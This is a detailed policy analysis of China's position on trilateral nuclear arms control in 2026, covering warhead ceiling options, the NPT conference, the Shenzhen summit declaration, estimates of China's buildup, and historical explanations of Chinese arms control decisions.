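A three-way agreement would need a rule for how many weapons each country could keep. The table applies three simple rules to SIPRI's estimates of usable warheads in January 2026 and shows a common ceiling at three levels. The figure of 1,550 comes from New START, although that treaty counted only deployed strategic warheads and the table includes all usable ones.

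| Rule | United States | Russia | China | American warheads for each Chinese one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeze at present stocks | 3,700 | 4,400 | 620 | 6.0 |
| One ceiling of 620 | 620 | 620 | 620 | 1.0 |
| One ceiling of 1,550 | 1,550 | 1,550 | 620, free to reach 1,550 | 2.5, falling to 1.0 if China builds up |
| One ceiling of 3,700 | 3,700 | 3,700 | 620, free to reach 3,700 | 6.0, falling to 1.0 if China builds up |
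| Equal cuts of 50 per cent | 1,850 | 2,200 | 310 | 6.0 |

China has the clearest objection to a freeze, because it would make the present six-to-one ratio of American to Chinese warheads permanent. The Pentagon projects that China will have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. If China had 1,000 by then and the United States still had 3,700, a freeze would fix the ratio at 3.7 to one. China could therefore expect better terms if it waited, which gives the United States a reason to seek an agreement soon.

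The other two powers would also have complaints about a freeze. The United States would have to accept Russia's lead of 700 warheads and could not add to its own arsenal in response to two rivals that together have 5,020. Russia would object if Britain and France remained free to build. Those two countries together have 515 usable warheads, and both have announced increases. Russian officials have previously asked that they join any multilateral talks.

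Fu's offer would today mean a ceiling of 620 warheads. The United States would have to give up 3,080 usable warheads and Russia 3,780, while China would give up none. Russia could also object that Britain and France together would then have almost as many warheads as Russia, on top of the American 620.

An equal limit of 1,550 warheads for each country would let China build another 930. American planners would worry that Russia and China might act together, leaving the United States with 1,550 warheads against their combined 3,100. China would probably object mainly to inspections, since the limit would not require it to cut its present force. A limit of 3,700 would be easier for the American military to accept today, but it would let China expand its arsenal sixfold, which Washington wants to prevent.

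Negotiators could also limit launchers. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China might accept a voluntary version of New START's launcher limit, which would not seriously restrict Britain or France either. But such an agreement could become unstable without formal verification, which is the part China would find hardest to accept.

Cutting every country's arsenal by the same percentage could leave China much less secure, even though it sounds fair. Suppose an American first strike destroyed 90 per cent of China's 620 warheads, and missile defences could stop 31 of the 62 that survived. China could still hit the United States with the other 31. If both countries first halved their arsenals, only 31 Chinese warheads would survive a strike that destroyed the same share, and the defences could stop all of them.

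Real defences would not work so neatly, and a smaller American arsenal might destroy a smaller share of China's. But the agreement would not have removed any interceptors, so China would have a sound reason to want missile defence included in the talks. The argument is much weaker against a high ceiling, which would let China build more warheads to get past the defences.

### China's demands at the 2026 NPT conference

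The NPT conference opened in New York on 27 April 2026, less than three months after New START lapsed. The United States proposed talks on what it called multilateral strategic stability and arms control. According to Global Times, China's delegation dismissed this as "more of a political show than a serious dialogue". It also rejected American talk of "three nuclear-weapon states" and accused Washington of trying to shift its duty to disarm onto others.

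The delegation then said that if the United States really wanted a safer world, it should join negotiations on a no-first-use treaty among the nuclear-weapon states and on a legal agreement on security assurances. The delegation also called on Washington to respond to Russia's proposal for what should follow New START, respect the UN Charter, and stop using or threatening force so readily.

None of these demands would have limited the number of Chinese warheads. The two proposed treaties were versions of what China had suggested in 1964, and a replacement for New START would probably have restricted only the United States and Russia. The demand about the UN Charter was so broad that China could always say Washington had not met it. Still, the delegation asked the United States only to consider and respond to China's treaty proposals, not to accept them before any talks.

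China's complaints were more specific and included the American refusal to rule out using nuclear weapons first, the nuclear protection Washington offers its allies, and Golden Dome, Trump's planned system of layered missile defences. The delegation also said the United States was spending nearly $100 billion a year on nuclear forces. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes nucléaires : Trump craint que la Chine rattrape les États-Unis* (2026) puts the figure at about $75 billion.

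Xi discussed nuclear issues with both Trump and Putin in May. *Beijing's Diplomatic Sequencing from Washington to Moscow*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, claims that he and Trump talked in Beijing about steps towards a possible three-way nuclear framework. Days later Xi and Putin issued a joint statement against Golden Dome, which they said would have "serious negative consequences for international security". They also agreed to stay in touch about nuclear arms control, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat*. Russia, which has far more warheads than China and is not a latecomer, therefore partly shared China's position on missile defence.

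### The refusal of October 2026

In an interview broadcast on 15 October, Trump told the television channel Newsmax that he was discussing "denuclearisation" with both Russia and China. He predicted that China would catch up with the United States within five years.

Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, replied the next day that China's nuclear forces were not remotely on the same scale as those of the United States and Russia, and that asking China to join disarmament talks "at this stage" was not fair, reasonable or possible. The Russian state news agency Sputnik reported her reply in Chinese in *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026).

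Mao's words "at this stage" left room for China to join later, presumably once the gap had narrowed. She did not say how narrow it would have to be, so China can keep building without ever having to admit that it has caught up enough.

On the same day, China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, told a UN committee that "the state with the largest nuclear arsenal" should make drastic and substantive reductions. Xinhua's *China calls for joint efforts to address risks, challenges in nuclear field* (2026) does not report him naming that state, but he criticised it for pursuing the world's "most robust, credible and modern nuclear deterrent", an American phrase. SIPRI estimates that Russia has the largest arsenal. Trump makes the same mistake when he says the United States has the most nuclear weapons.

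Li's wording also differed from Guo's in February 2025, when China called on both powers to disarm first. Li criticised only Washington, which was convenient for a government that had just issued a joint statement with Moscow on missile defence, but one speech is not enough to show a change of policy.

### The Shenzhen summit

Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, alongside a summit of Asian and Pacific economies. It was the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. Trump had already met Xi separately that day, their third meeting of the year, and he also met Putin alone.

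The three-way talks lasted just over an hour. Trump said in his opening remarks that the three countries were in a unique position to discuss reducing nuclear weapons and the risk of their use. He acknowledged that giving up such weapons was not easy. Xi called nuclear weapons a "Sword of Damocles" hanging over humanity and repeated China's call to prohibit and destroy them completely.

The leaders then released a short declaration with four numbered points, only the last of which concerns nuclear weapons (Xinhua, *Full text*, 2026). In it they reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The other points deal with reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court.

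The declaration sets no limit on any country's weapons and gives no start date for the dialogue. It also contains no agenda, inspection plan or commitment to negotiate a treaty. Putin told reporters afterwards that the leaders had not set ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

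The sentence about nuclear war was not new either, since Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev had first agreed on it in 1985. China endorsed it in January 2022 with the other four recognised nuclear powers, in the White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). The five governments also said that nuclear weapons should serve defensive purposes and deter aggression, which the leaders in Shenzhen did not repeat. Russia, one of the five, launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine about seven weeks after the statement, so signing such words had not been a reliable sign of calmer relations.

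China agreed for the first time to discuss nuclear risks in a group of three, having previously done so only with Washington alone or in the group of five. Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*, which summarises an analysis from the American website Responsible Statecraft, treats this as the most important result of the summit. China did not formally contradict itself, because a dialogue about risks is not a negotiation about numbers. But it did give up part of its objection to the three-way format. In the spring, its delegation had complained that Washington was putting China in the same class as the two largest powers.

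Xi also called for regular high-level exchanges, open channels of communication and mechanisms to prevent crises and misunderstandings. The declaration did not include these ideas. Acting on them would be a change from 2024, when China suspended arms control talks with the United States over a dispute about Taiwan. Such channels are most useful when relations are bad, so a government that closes them in protest loses much of their benefit.

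### What Xi left out

Before the meeting, Xinhua released a statement by Xi that omitted China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China enters arms control talks. The Arms Control Association noted the omission. *Xi Jinping calls for a nuclear weapons-free world*, a longer summary of his remarks in Chitral News that relies on Chinese state television, also omits the demand.

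The simpler explanation for Xi's not repeating the demand that both guests disarm first is that he was hosting a meeting meant to display good relations, and a public demand would have spoiled the occasion. He may instead have been signalling that China was ready to relax the demand, since his officials had stated it only five weeks earlier and he could easily have repeated it. But he spoke of destroying nuclear weapons "over time" and made no offer to limit China's own.

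On 20 November Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that he understood China's position on arms control to be the same as before, according to Interfax's *Рябков не видит оснований для скорого возобновления диалога о ядерных вооружениях*. Russia had just taken part in the talks, so it would have been in a good position to notice a change. Xi's silence is weak evidence that China has dropped the demand unless Chinese officials also stop making it.

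### Trump's remark about 2,000 weapons

On the morning of the summit, Fox News asked Trump about China's nuclear buildup. He said he would love China to stop, but that its leaders would ask for something in return. Bloomberg's *Trump pushes for reluctant Xi to curb China's nuclear arsenal* quotes him imagining or recalling their reply, in which they say "OK, we'll do it" but ask whether the United States would cut its arsenal by 2,000 weapons. Trump said the United States did not need 4,000, but that such a cut would be hard for him. He also said he would be happy with inspections in all three countries.

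It isn't clear that China ever made this request. Trump was speaking before the three-way meeting, so he could not have been describing it, though he might have been recalling an earlier conversation with Xi. A longer version of the remark in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, in *Трамп допустил инспекции ядерных арсеналов США, России и Китая*, makes it sound more hypothetical. In that version, Trump begins by saying that if someone told him to cut 2,000 warheads, it would be difficult. Xi's published remarks from Shenzhen contain no such figure.

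If the request was real, it would be a significant change, because China has generally avoided naming a number since 1982, when it asked the superpowers to cut their arsenals by half. Yeni Şafak's *Trump says nuclear powers need only 'about 10' weapons* reports that Trump put the American total at 4,000, so a cut of 2,000 would again be half. China would also be offering to stop its buildup in return, as it offered to do in 1982. But 2,000 is a round number, and Trump might have chosen it himself.

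By SIPRI's figures, the exchange would leave the United States with 1,700 usable warheads and China with 620. The United States would have 2.7 times as many as China, down from six times as many. China would gain a large American reduction without giving up any existing warheads.

Washington could hardly agree to this with China alone. Russia would still have 4,400 warheads, about 2.6 times the reduced American total. If Russia also had to cut to 1,700, it would give up 2,700 warheads and would probably want something in return, such as limits on missile defence or on Britain and France. China's supposed condition is less demanding than the one Fu named in 2020, but the United States would need Russia's help to meet it.

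### After Shenzhen

Officials gave few details about the next steps. The Korea Times reports that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, promised coordination "at working level". On 20 November, Trump told reporters in Washington that China was building nuclear weapons at a "hot and heavy" pace and would catch up within ten years. A month earlier, he had said five years. His secretary of state, Marco Rubio, argued that it would be dangerous for the three leaders not to talk regularly. Erin Dumbacher of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research group, called the declaration "far from meaningful arms control" but a reasonable start, according to WFTV's *China's nuclear buildup is 'hot and heavy,' Trump says*.

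Ryabkov was more cautious. He told Interfax there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks soon, whether between Russia and the United States or among all three countries, or even to discuss their format, but he thought the declaration could serve as a starting point. On 25 November Yuri Ushakov, an aide to Putin, said the three foreign ministries would continue working on the subjects the leaders had discussed and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru's *Ушаков* (2026).

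Ryabkov also said that nuclear risks could not be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability, including new military technologies. China has made a similar argument about missile defence and weapons in space. If Russia and China both insist on this, the three governments could spend a long time arguing about the agenda, as the Conference on Disarmament did when its members tried to link the fissile material cut-off to other subjects.

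An agreement to give notice of missile launches would be a smaller first step. Russia already has one with the United States and another with China, so the main one missing is between the United States and China. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests that China could also open a round-the-clock office for urgent messages, as the United States and Russia have done.

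## Since 2020: the nuclear buildup and whether parity would change China's stance

China's argument that it is too far behind to negotiate gets weaker as its arsenal grows. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026) reports that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that could not reach the continental United States. It now has about 620. If the gap is what keeps China out of talks on limits, the pace of the buildup gives some idea of when that obstacle might disappear. But China might also lose interest in limits once it has the force it wants.

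### What the estimates rest on

China has never published the size of its arsenal, so the figures in the table are estimates from the Pentagon, SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists, a research group in Washington. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) gives the Federation's newest estimate and collects the Pentagon's earlier ones. The Federation's other figures come from the same team's *Chinese nuclear weapons 2024* (2024) and *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025).

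| Date | Chinese warheads | Who made the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | 320 | SIPRI |
| 2020 | Low 200s | Pentagon |
| 2022 | More than 400 | Pentagon |
| 2023 | More than 500 | Pentagon |
| January 2024 | About 500 | Federation of American Scientists |
| 2024 | More than 600 | Pentagon |
| Early 2025 | About 600 | SIPRI and the Federation |
| December 2025 | Low 600s through 2024 | Pentagon |
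| 2026 | About 620 | SIPRI and the Federation |

The Pentagon's figures show China's arsenal roughly tripling in four years, growing by about 100 warheads a year. SIPRI's figures show it almost doubling in six years, growing by about 50 a year. Most of the difference arises because SIPRI's count for 2020 was about 100 warheads higher than the Pentagon's.

The three organisations now agree closely, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both the SIPRI and the Federation estimates. They count launchers, submarines and bombers, judge how many warheads each probably has, and check their estimates against official statements, news reports and private conversations with officials. The Pentagon has intelligence they lack, but it rarely publishes its evidence, and Kristensen and colleagues warn that official assessments can reflect worst-case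 thinking. To match the Pentagon's total from the forces they can see, they have to assign up to 160 warheads to China's new missile silos. Without those warheads, their count would be nearer 460.

### The silo fields

In March 2020, China began building missile silos in three northern desert areas: 120 at Yumen, 110 at Hami and 90 at Yulin. Outside analysts found them on commercial satellite images in 2021. China is also building 30 silos for older liquid-fuelled missiles in the mountains of central and eastern China.

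Silos are fixed targets, but these are about three kilometres apart, which would make it hard to destroy two with one warhead, and they are beyond the reach of American conventional cruise missiles. An attacker who could not tell which silos held missiles would have to hit all 320. At two warheads for each, that would take 640, about two-fifths of the warheads New START allowed the United States to deploy. China could therefore greatly increase the number of warheads needed for a first strike even if it left many silos empty.

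The Pentagon reported in December 2025 that China had probably loaded more than 100 of its missile silos. Kristensen and colleagues searched satellite images from several companies and saw no widespread loading, though they acknowledge that they could have missed it. Some silos may not have worked properly. American intelligence reported in early 2024 that corruption had left some with faulty lids. In spring 2024, camouflage covers appeared over more than 30 silos at Yumen, probably to hide repairs.

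### How long it would take to reach 1,550

China would need another 930 warheads to reach 1,550, the old New START limit. Its fastest recent yearly increase was about 100, during 2024, and its slowest was about 20, during 2025. The table starts from 620 warheads in January 2026 and also includes the six-year average.

| Warheads added each year | 1,000 warheads | 1,550 warheads | 3,700 warheads, the present US stock |
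| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | Late 2029 | 2035 | 2056 |
| 50 | 2033 | 2044 | 2087 |
| 20 | 2045 | 2072 | 2180 |

These dates show that we can learn little from a single year's increase. The Pentagon still expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, although it acknowledged in its latest report that production had slowed. To pass 1,000 by the end of 2030, China would have to add at least 76 warheads a year, nearly four times its increase in 2025. Kristensen and colleagues think the Pentagon simply projected the growth from 2019 to 2023 forward. In 2022, the Pentagon used the same trend to project about 1,500 warheads by 2035, a figure it has left out of its reports since 2023.

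Earlier American forecasts were also unreliable. In 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994, which is more than it has today. Some current predictions imply even faster growth than the Pentagon's. In *The 2025 Pentagon Assessment of Chinese Nuclear Weapons Capabilities*, Schneider (2026) quotes General Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, as expecting China "at least to triple its stockpile by 2035", which would require adding about 120 warheads a year. To match the American stock within ten years, as Trump predicted after Shenzhen, China would have to add about 308 a year.

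Comparing China's total with a limit on deployed warheads also overstates China's relative strength. SIPRI estimates that China has deployed at most 34 warheads, while the United States and Russia have each deployed about 1,800, according to El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030*. The United States therefore leads China by more than fifty to one in deployed warheads, compared with six to one in usable warheads.

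China could narrow the gap in deployed warheads much faster than the gap in total stockpiles. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that it has missiles for more than 300 of its intercontinental launchers, and that these missiles can carry over 400 warheads. By fitting them with warheads now in storage, China could expand its deployed force more than tenfold. Negotiators would have to decide whether to limit deployed warheads or total stockpiles before they could agree on how far behind China is.

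### Material for more warheads

According to a 2023 estimate, China has about 2.9 tonnes of plutonium for weapons. Kristensen and colleagues think its existing material could support about 1,000 warheads. If every warhead contains plutonium, they could use no more than 2.9 kilograms each on average. At that rate, 1,550 warheads would need about 4.5 tonnes, 1.6 tonnes more than China's estimated stock.

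China is building two fast reactors at Xiapu, on its south-eastern coast, that by some estimates could produce more than 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. They could make up the shortage in about five years if they ran as planned and China used all of this plutonium for weapons. China says the reactors are for civilian use. Other countries have had serious trouble running such reactors, and the first Chinese one was probably still in testing in early 2025. China also stopped reporting its stock of separated plutonium to the IAEA after 2017, which makes the stock harder for outsiders to estimate.

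Experts disagree about how much the supply of fissile material limits China's buildup. Zhang considers it a weaker constraint than many people assume. Hindustan Times' *Nuclear-arms control is on hold until China catches up* claims that China has barely enough plutonium and too little enriched uranium for about 1,780 warheads, but adds that its uranium enrichment has risen by half since the start of 2025. If China resumes producing fissile material for weapons, it will find a cut-off treaty harder to accept, because the treaty would interrupt a programme that was dormant when China first supported the idea.

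### Why China is building

Zhang thinks that China wants above all to make sure enough of its missiles would survive an American first strike. He argues that Chinese leaders have always sized the force against their main adversary. In the 1980s that was the Soviet Union, and once China could strike back at Soviet cities, it stopped building warheads and producing fissile material. That force could do little against the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011 China came to see the United States as its main adversary, and it settled the scale of the new force during Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016.

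The Carnegie Endowment (2021), a research centre in Washington, reported that Chinese experts had worried for decades about American missile defences and precise conventional weapons. Conventional weapons could destroy Chinese missiles before either side had used a nuclear weapon, leaving fewer to get past the defences. For most of that time China's leaders saw no immediate threat and had other priorities, so new American technology alone does not explain when the rapid buildup began. Zhang's account explains the timing better. Goldstein (2022), in *Raising the Minimum*, also connects the buildup to worsening relations, American missile defence and American nuclear doctrine, and does not think that China is seeking numerical superiority.

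China is also preparing to launch its missiles more quickly. The Pentagon sees China's new silos and warning satellites as steps towards launching before incoming warheads land. Kristensen and colleagues, citing 2023 work by Fravel, Hiim and Trøan, argue that these preparations do not necessarily mean China's nuclear posture is more aggressive. China may only want the option of moving or launching its forces before an attack destroys them, and the United States and Russia already have plans to launch on warning.

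Chinese researchers have also recently warned that AI could help the United States find, track and destroy Chinese missiles before China could respond, according to a summary in Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, of a New York Times review of more than a hundred Chinese studies. Like missile defence, this possibility makes it hard for China to say how many warheads are enough.

Other analysts think China wants leverage over Taiwan. *La corsa della Cina alle armi nucleari e il ruolo dell'IA* (2026), from the Italian news agency AGI, describes Chinese military writings about a "nuclear shield". The shield was originally meant to deter the United States from using nuclear weapons against an invasion fleet or Chinese cities. In more recent writings, it is also expected to discourage Washington from defending Taiwan with conventional forces. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing weapons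 of less than 10 kilotons, which would be more useful in a regional war than for destroying cities.

Survival and leverage are hard to tell apart as motives, because the missiles that make retaliation certain would also make an American president more cautious about fighting over Taiwan. The remote silos and China's decision to stop building in the 1980s support Zhang's emphasis on survival. But China would have less need for small regional weapons if it only wanted its force to survive, so Taiwan probably explains part of the programme.

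A wish for status may matter too. War on the Rocks' *Rethinking Strategic Stability with China*, by a writer with 20 years as a military officer in the nuclear field, attributes China's resistance to arms control to dissatisfaction with how other powers rank it. This explains Chinese complaints about exclusion better than it explains the size of the arsenal, because China kept a small force for decades after Chen Yi called nuclear weapons the mark of a first-class power in 1963.

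Tong Zhao, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, is less sure that China has a settled plan. In *Untangling the Nuclear Knot* (2026), he writes that the nuclear relationship increasingly results from widening "perception gaps rather than deliberate strategic design". The Carnegie Endowment (2024) had questioned whether China still wanted only a stable balance with the United States, given its interest in launching under attack and its declared aim of a "powerful strategic deterrent capability system". If Zhao is right, Chinese leaders may not have decided how many warheads they want, and American officials who assume the goal is parity may be inferring too much from the silos.

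### What happened when the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union is the obvious precedent for a latecomer that accepted limits after closing the gap. In January 1964, when the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, President Johnson proposed that both sides freeze their numbers of strategic bombers and missiles. Moscow rejected the proposal, which would have kept it behind. By 1969 the Soviet Union had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States, and that November the two countries opened talks on strategic arms in Helsinki. In 1972 they agreed to freeze their numbers of missile launchers and limit their missile defences.

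The Soviet Union had matched the United States only in launchers, and still had fewer than half as many warheads. China has already caught up in launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that in January 2026 it had more of them for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. Yet in October China's Foreign Ministry said it was unreasonable to ask China to join disarmament talks.

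The comparison is a little unfair to China, because many of its silos may be empty and it has only six ballistic-missile submarines, fewer than half as many as either the United States or Russia. Kristensen and Korda think that by about 2030 China could have at least as many intercontinental missiles as either country, not just as many launchers. If China still refuses to talk then, the Soviet precedent will look much less useful.

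Conditions other than parity also changed in 1969. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that year, which gave Moscow a reason to improve relations with Washington, and both superpowers wanted to avoid an expensive race in missile defence. Moscow had already signed the PTBT and agreed to a hotline with Washington in 1963, while it was still far behind in nuclear weapons. A latecomer can therefore accept some agreements well before parity, particularly ones that leave it free to keep building weapons.

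### Would parity open talks?

Chinese state media have come close to promising that parity would change China's stance. In 2026 a People's Daily commentary said that nuclear negotiations must rest on "parity in scale and parity in responsibility". The Hindustan Times article likewise predicts that China will stay out of talks until it can negotiate as an equal. Once China neared parity, an equal ceiling would no longer preserve a large gap between the two arsenals, and China would have more missiles to offer in exchange for American concessions.

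China might also have more need for a ceiling once it had caught up in deployed warheads. The United States has about 1,900 usable but undeployed warheads, and it could load some of them onto existing missiles faster than China could build new ones. An agreement that prevented this would protect China's gains. The Soviet Union had a similar reason to negotiate in 1969, because the United States was about to put several warheads on each missile, although the 1972 agreement did not prevent that.

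The opposing argument is that China wants limits mainly because it feels vulnerable. If its nuclear force could certainly retaliate, China would lose much of that fear and have less reason to accept inspections. If the force also kept the United States out of a war over Taiwan, Beijing would be reluctant to bargain it away. China might also continue to distrust arms control. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* traces the belief that such agreements are meant to trick or restrict China back to the PTBT, and finds that this belief has continued to influence Chinese policy.

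The Chinese government's November 2025 white paper does not clearly support either view. In it, China calls for new efforts on multilateral arms control, and claims that it keeps its forces "at the minimum level required for national security" and "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". But China has never defined the minimum level or an arms race, so an arsenal of almost any size could fit these claims. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's expanding arms control agenda* concludes that China avoids commitments on both openness and numerical limits.

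The white paper also fits badly with the People's Daily's condition. If China does not intend to build up to American levels, parity can come only from American and Russian cuts, and the condition amounts to the old demand that the two largest powers reduce first. If it does, its promise never to join an arms race is hard to believe.

Some Chinese explanations for staying out of arms control talks have little to do with the size of arsenals. The Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026), a Chinese perspective published in July, complains that the United States "never took Chinese concerns seriously". On 15 October, according to Sputnik, China's embassy in Washington said that consultations on arms control were possible if the United States created the right conditions, particularly by respecting Beijing's key interests. The next day, the Foreign Ministry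 spokeswoman blamed the size of the American and Russian arsenals. A larger Chinese arsenal would address the spokeswoman's objection but not the embassy's.

China may also stop well short of parity, as it did in the 1980s. Zhang regards parity as impossible and expects the size of the buildup to depend heavily on American missile defences and weapons that can destroy Chinese missiles. If so, confidence in its ability to retaliate would be more likely to change China's position than reaching any particular number of warheads. Once confident, China might stop building without signing an agreement, which would reduce the danger of an arms race but leave Washington without inspections or a promise that the pause would last.

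### What to watch for

If the gap in numbers is the real obstacle, China's conditions should become more specific as the gap narrows. Officials might name a ratio, a number of launchers or a level of American cuts that would satisfy them, or start discussing which weapons a treaty should count. If they replace the objection about numbers with new demands about Taiwan or American alliances, parity was probably never the main issue. Demands about missile defence would be harder to interpret, because China has a sound reason to make them.

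Washington could test this by offering to limit its Golden Dome defences in return for a ceiling on Chinese launchers. If China mainly wants its deterrent to survive, it would have good reason to make a counter-offer, even with far fewer warheads than the United States. A refusal to discuss the exchange would suggest that China values the freedom to build for other reasons.

China's handling of its plutonium would provide evidence of its intentions that does not depend on diplomats. If China resumed its plutonium reports to the IAEA, or let inspectors confirm that the plutonium from Xiapu stays in civilian use, that would suggest it has a limit in mind. Making large new stocks for weapons after filling its silos and putting more missiles at sea would greatly weaken the case that it will stop once it feels secure. The small increase in 2025 does not settle the question, because production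 problems, purges in the missile forces or errors in the estimates could also explain it.

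## Which explanation fits the whole record

What China does with a larger arsenal will depend partly on why it accepted some limits and refused others while its arsenal was small. Scholars and officials have offered four main explanations, which partly overlap.

### Catching up, image, learning and principle

The catching-up explanation is that China refuses limits that would keep it behind other powers, and joins once it has the weapons it needs. Wu (2025), a Chinese scholar, gives a version of this explanation in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* He writes that Beijing has often seen arms control as a tool the superpowers use to restrain it, so it first builds its ability to retaliate and leaves reassurance for later. He traces this attitude to American nuclear threats in the 1950s and to the test-ban talks. *China and Nuclear Arms Control* (2023), an archived Cold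 War assessment, similarly concludes that Beijing was softening its image but still wanted freedom to expand its nuclear forces.

According to the image explanation, China joins agreements when refusal would damage its reputation or leave it isolated. Gill and Medeiros, in *Foreign and Domestic Influences on China's Arms Control and Nonproliferation Policies* (2000), point out that China's most constructive steps coincided with its effort to escape isolation after the Tiananmen killings. In his 2002 dissertation, Medeiros puts more weight on American rewards and threats, but the dissertation deals mainly with exports, so it explains less about limits on China's own weapons.

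The learning explanation is that contact with foreign diplomats and scientists changed what Chinese officials thought arms control was for, and so what their government wanted from it. A government that has only adapted pursues its old aims by new means. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston posed this choice in the title of a 1996 article, "Learning Versus Adaptation". In *Social States* (2008), he examined how Chinese diplomats behaved in security institutions from 1980 to 2000, looking for signs that they copied others, changed their minds, or responded to approval and disapproval. He concluded that growing contact had led them to accept commitments that restrained China more.

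An official who responds to disapproval may just be protecting China's image, so only a change of mind clearly counts as learning. Garrett and Glaser's *Chinese perspectives on nuclear arms control* (1995–96) makes the stronger claim that discussions with Americans changed Chinese thinking and cites China's decision to join the NPT as evidence.

China's government says its record follows from principle. In its 1995 white paper, the State Council Information Office wrote that all countries, "big or small", had an equal right to take part in arms control decisions, and that the powers with the largest arsenals bore a special responsibility. It accused those powers of aiming "the spearhead of arms control" at developing countries. In the November 2025 white paper, which China Daily published, the government claims that China has the "most stable, consistent and predictable nuclear policy" of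 any nuclear-weapon state.

### Seven decisions compared

The last column of the table is a judgement about which explanation would have led an observer to expect what China did.

| Decision | Where China stood | What the limit would have cost it | What it did | Which explanation predicted it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1963: Partial Test Ban Treaty | No tests yet, and a first bomb fourteen months away | A harder first test and less data | Denounced the treaty and proposed abolition | Catching up and principle |
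| 1968: Non-Proliferation Treaty | Had a hydrogen bomb and qualified as a nuclear-weapon state | Very little | Denounced the treaty | Principle |
| 1986: end of atmospheric tests | Had tested only underground since 1980 | The option to resume | Made a political promise | Catching up and image |
| 1992: Non-Proliferation Treaty | Had a small arsenal and a nuclear export trade | Some freedom to export, but no weapons | Joined | Catching up, image and learning |
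| 1996: Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Had 45 tests and probably its next warhead designs | A lasting gap in test data | Finished its tests and signed, but has not ratified | Image for signing, catching up for the timing |
| Fissile material cut-off, since 1994 | Had a small stock and had reportedly stopped production | The option to restart | Supported a treaty, then linked it to talks on space weapons | Catching up |
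| Three-way limits, since 2018 | Grew from about 290 warheads in 2019 to about 620 | A lasting gap under a freeze, but no warheads under a high ceiling | Refused talks on numbers, but agreed to discuss risks | Catching up and principle |

China's desire to catch up fits more of these decisions than any other explanation, but it doesn't explain why, in 1968, China denounced a treaty that would have constrained it little. An objection on principle explains that refusal better, because the treaty did divide states into two classes.

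But principle does not easily explain why China joined the NPT in 1992, when the treaty's terms had not changed, and supported making it permanent three years later. China has consistently supported abolition and no first use, neither of which has limited how many weapons it could build. It has been much less consistent about treaties that favour the nuclear powers, and its main objection to the NPT faded as it came to value its own status as one of those powers.

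The image explanation doesn't fit the 1960s well, because China rejected both treaties while most governments accepted them. A narrower version fits better: China gives way when it is the last holdout among the five recognised nuclear powers. When France announced in 1991 that it would join the NPT, China became the only one of the five still outside it. After France's last test in January 1996, China was also the only country still testing. The narrower version is consistent with China's lack of numerical limits too, since no treaty caps British or French warheads either. But it doesn't explain China's position on fissile material, because China is the only one of the five that still hasn't declared a halt to production.

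China's refusal to commit to exchanging launch notices with the United States is harder to explain, because China would not have to give up any warheads. Wu (2025), in *Keeping Pace with the Times*, argues that China's arms control tradition puts great value on secrecy. But China does exchange such notices with Russia. The Union of Concerned Scientists says that China does not want to separate nuclear issues from the rest of a relationship, which would explain why it treats the two countries differently.

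### The hard case of 1996

China probably gave up more by signing the CTBT than by accepting any other nuclear agreement. Wu writes that the treaty froze the difference in test experience and held China's programme at a low technical level, particularly in reliability and the design of new warheads.

The catching-up explanation can account for the signature if China wanted only enough tests for its own force. But this argument can become circular, because whenever China signs something, a defender of the theory can say that China must have had enough. Avoiding this requires evidence of what China thought, before it signed, would be enough.

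That evidence is mixed. China's designers had planned since 1986 to finish their work before a ban. Gill and Medeiros cite a 1999 government statement that China had mastered neutron bombs and smaller warheads in the 1970s and 1980s, although Beijing was then denying that it had stolen American designs and so had reason to stress its own achievements. But Gill and Medeiros also found that the military and the weapons laboratories argued during the negotiations that China was "not technically ready" to sign. Both groups worried that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without tests and might deploy missile defences.

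The Foreign Ministry argued for signing, saying that China's standing as a responsible great power was at stake and that a treaty would help create the peaceful conditions China needed for economic growth. It also hoped that signing would encourage the United States and Russia to disarm further. The leadership sided with the ministry over the military, which had recommended that China continue testing. Gill and Medeiros rely partly on interviews for this account, and diplomats may have exaggerated their influence. If the account is broadly right, China's leaders signed even though the people best placed to judge thought the country had not tested enough.

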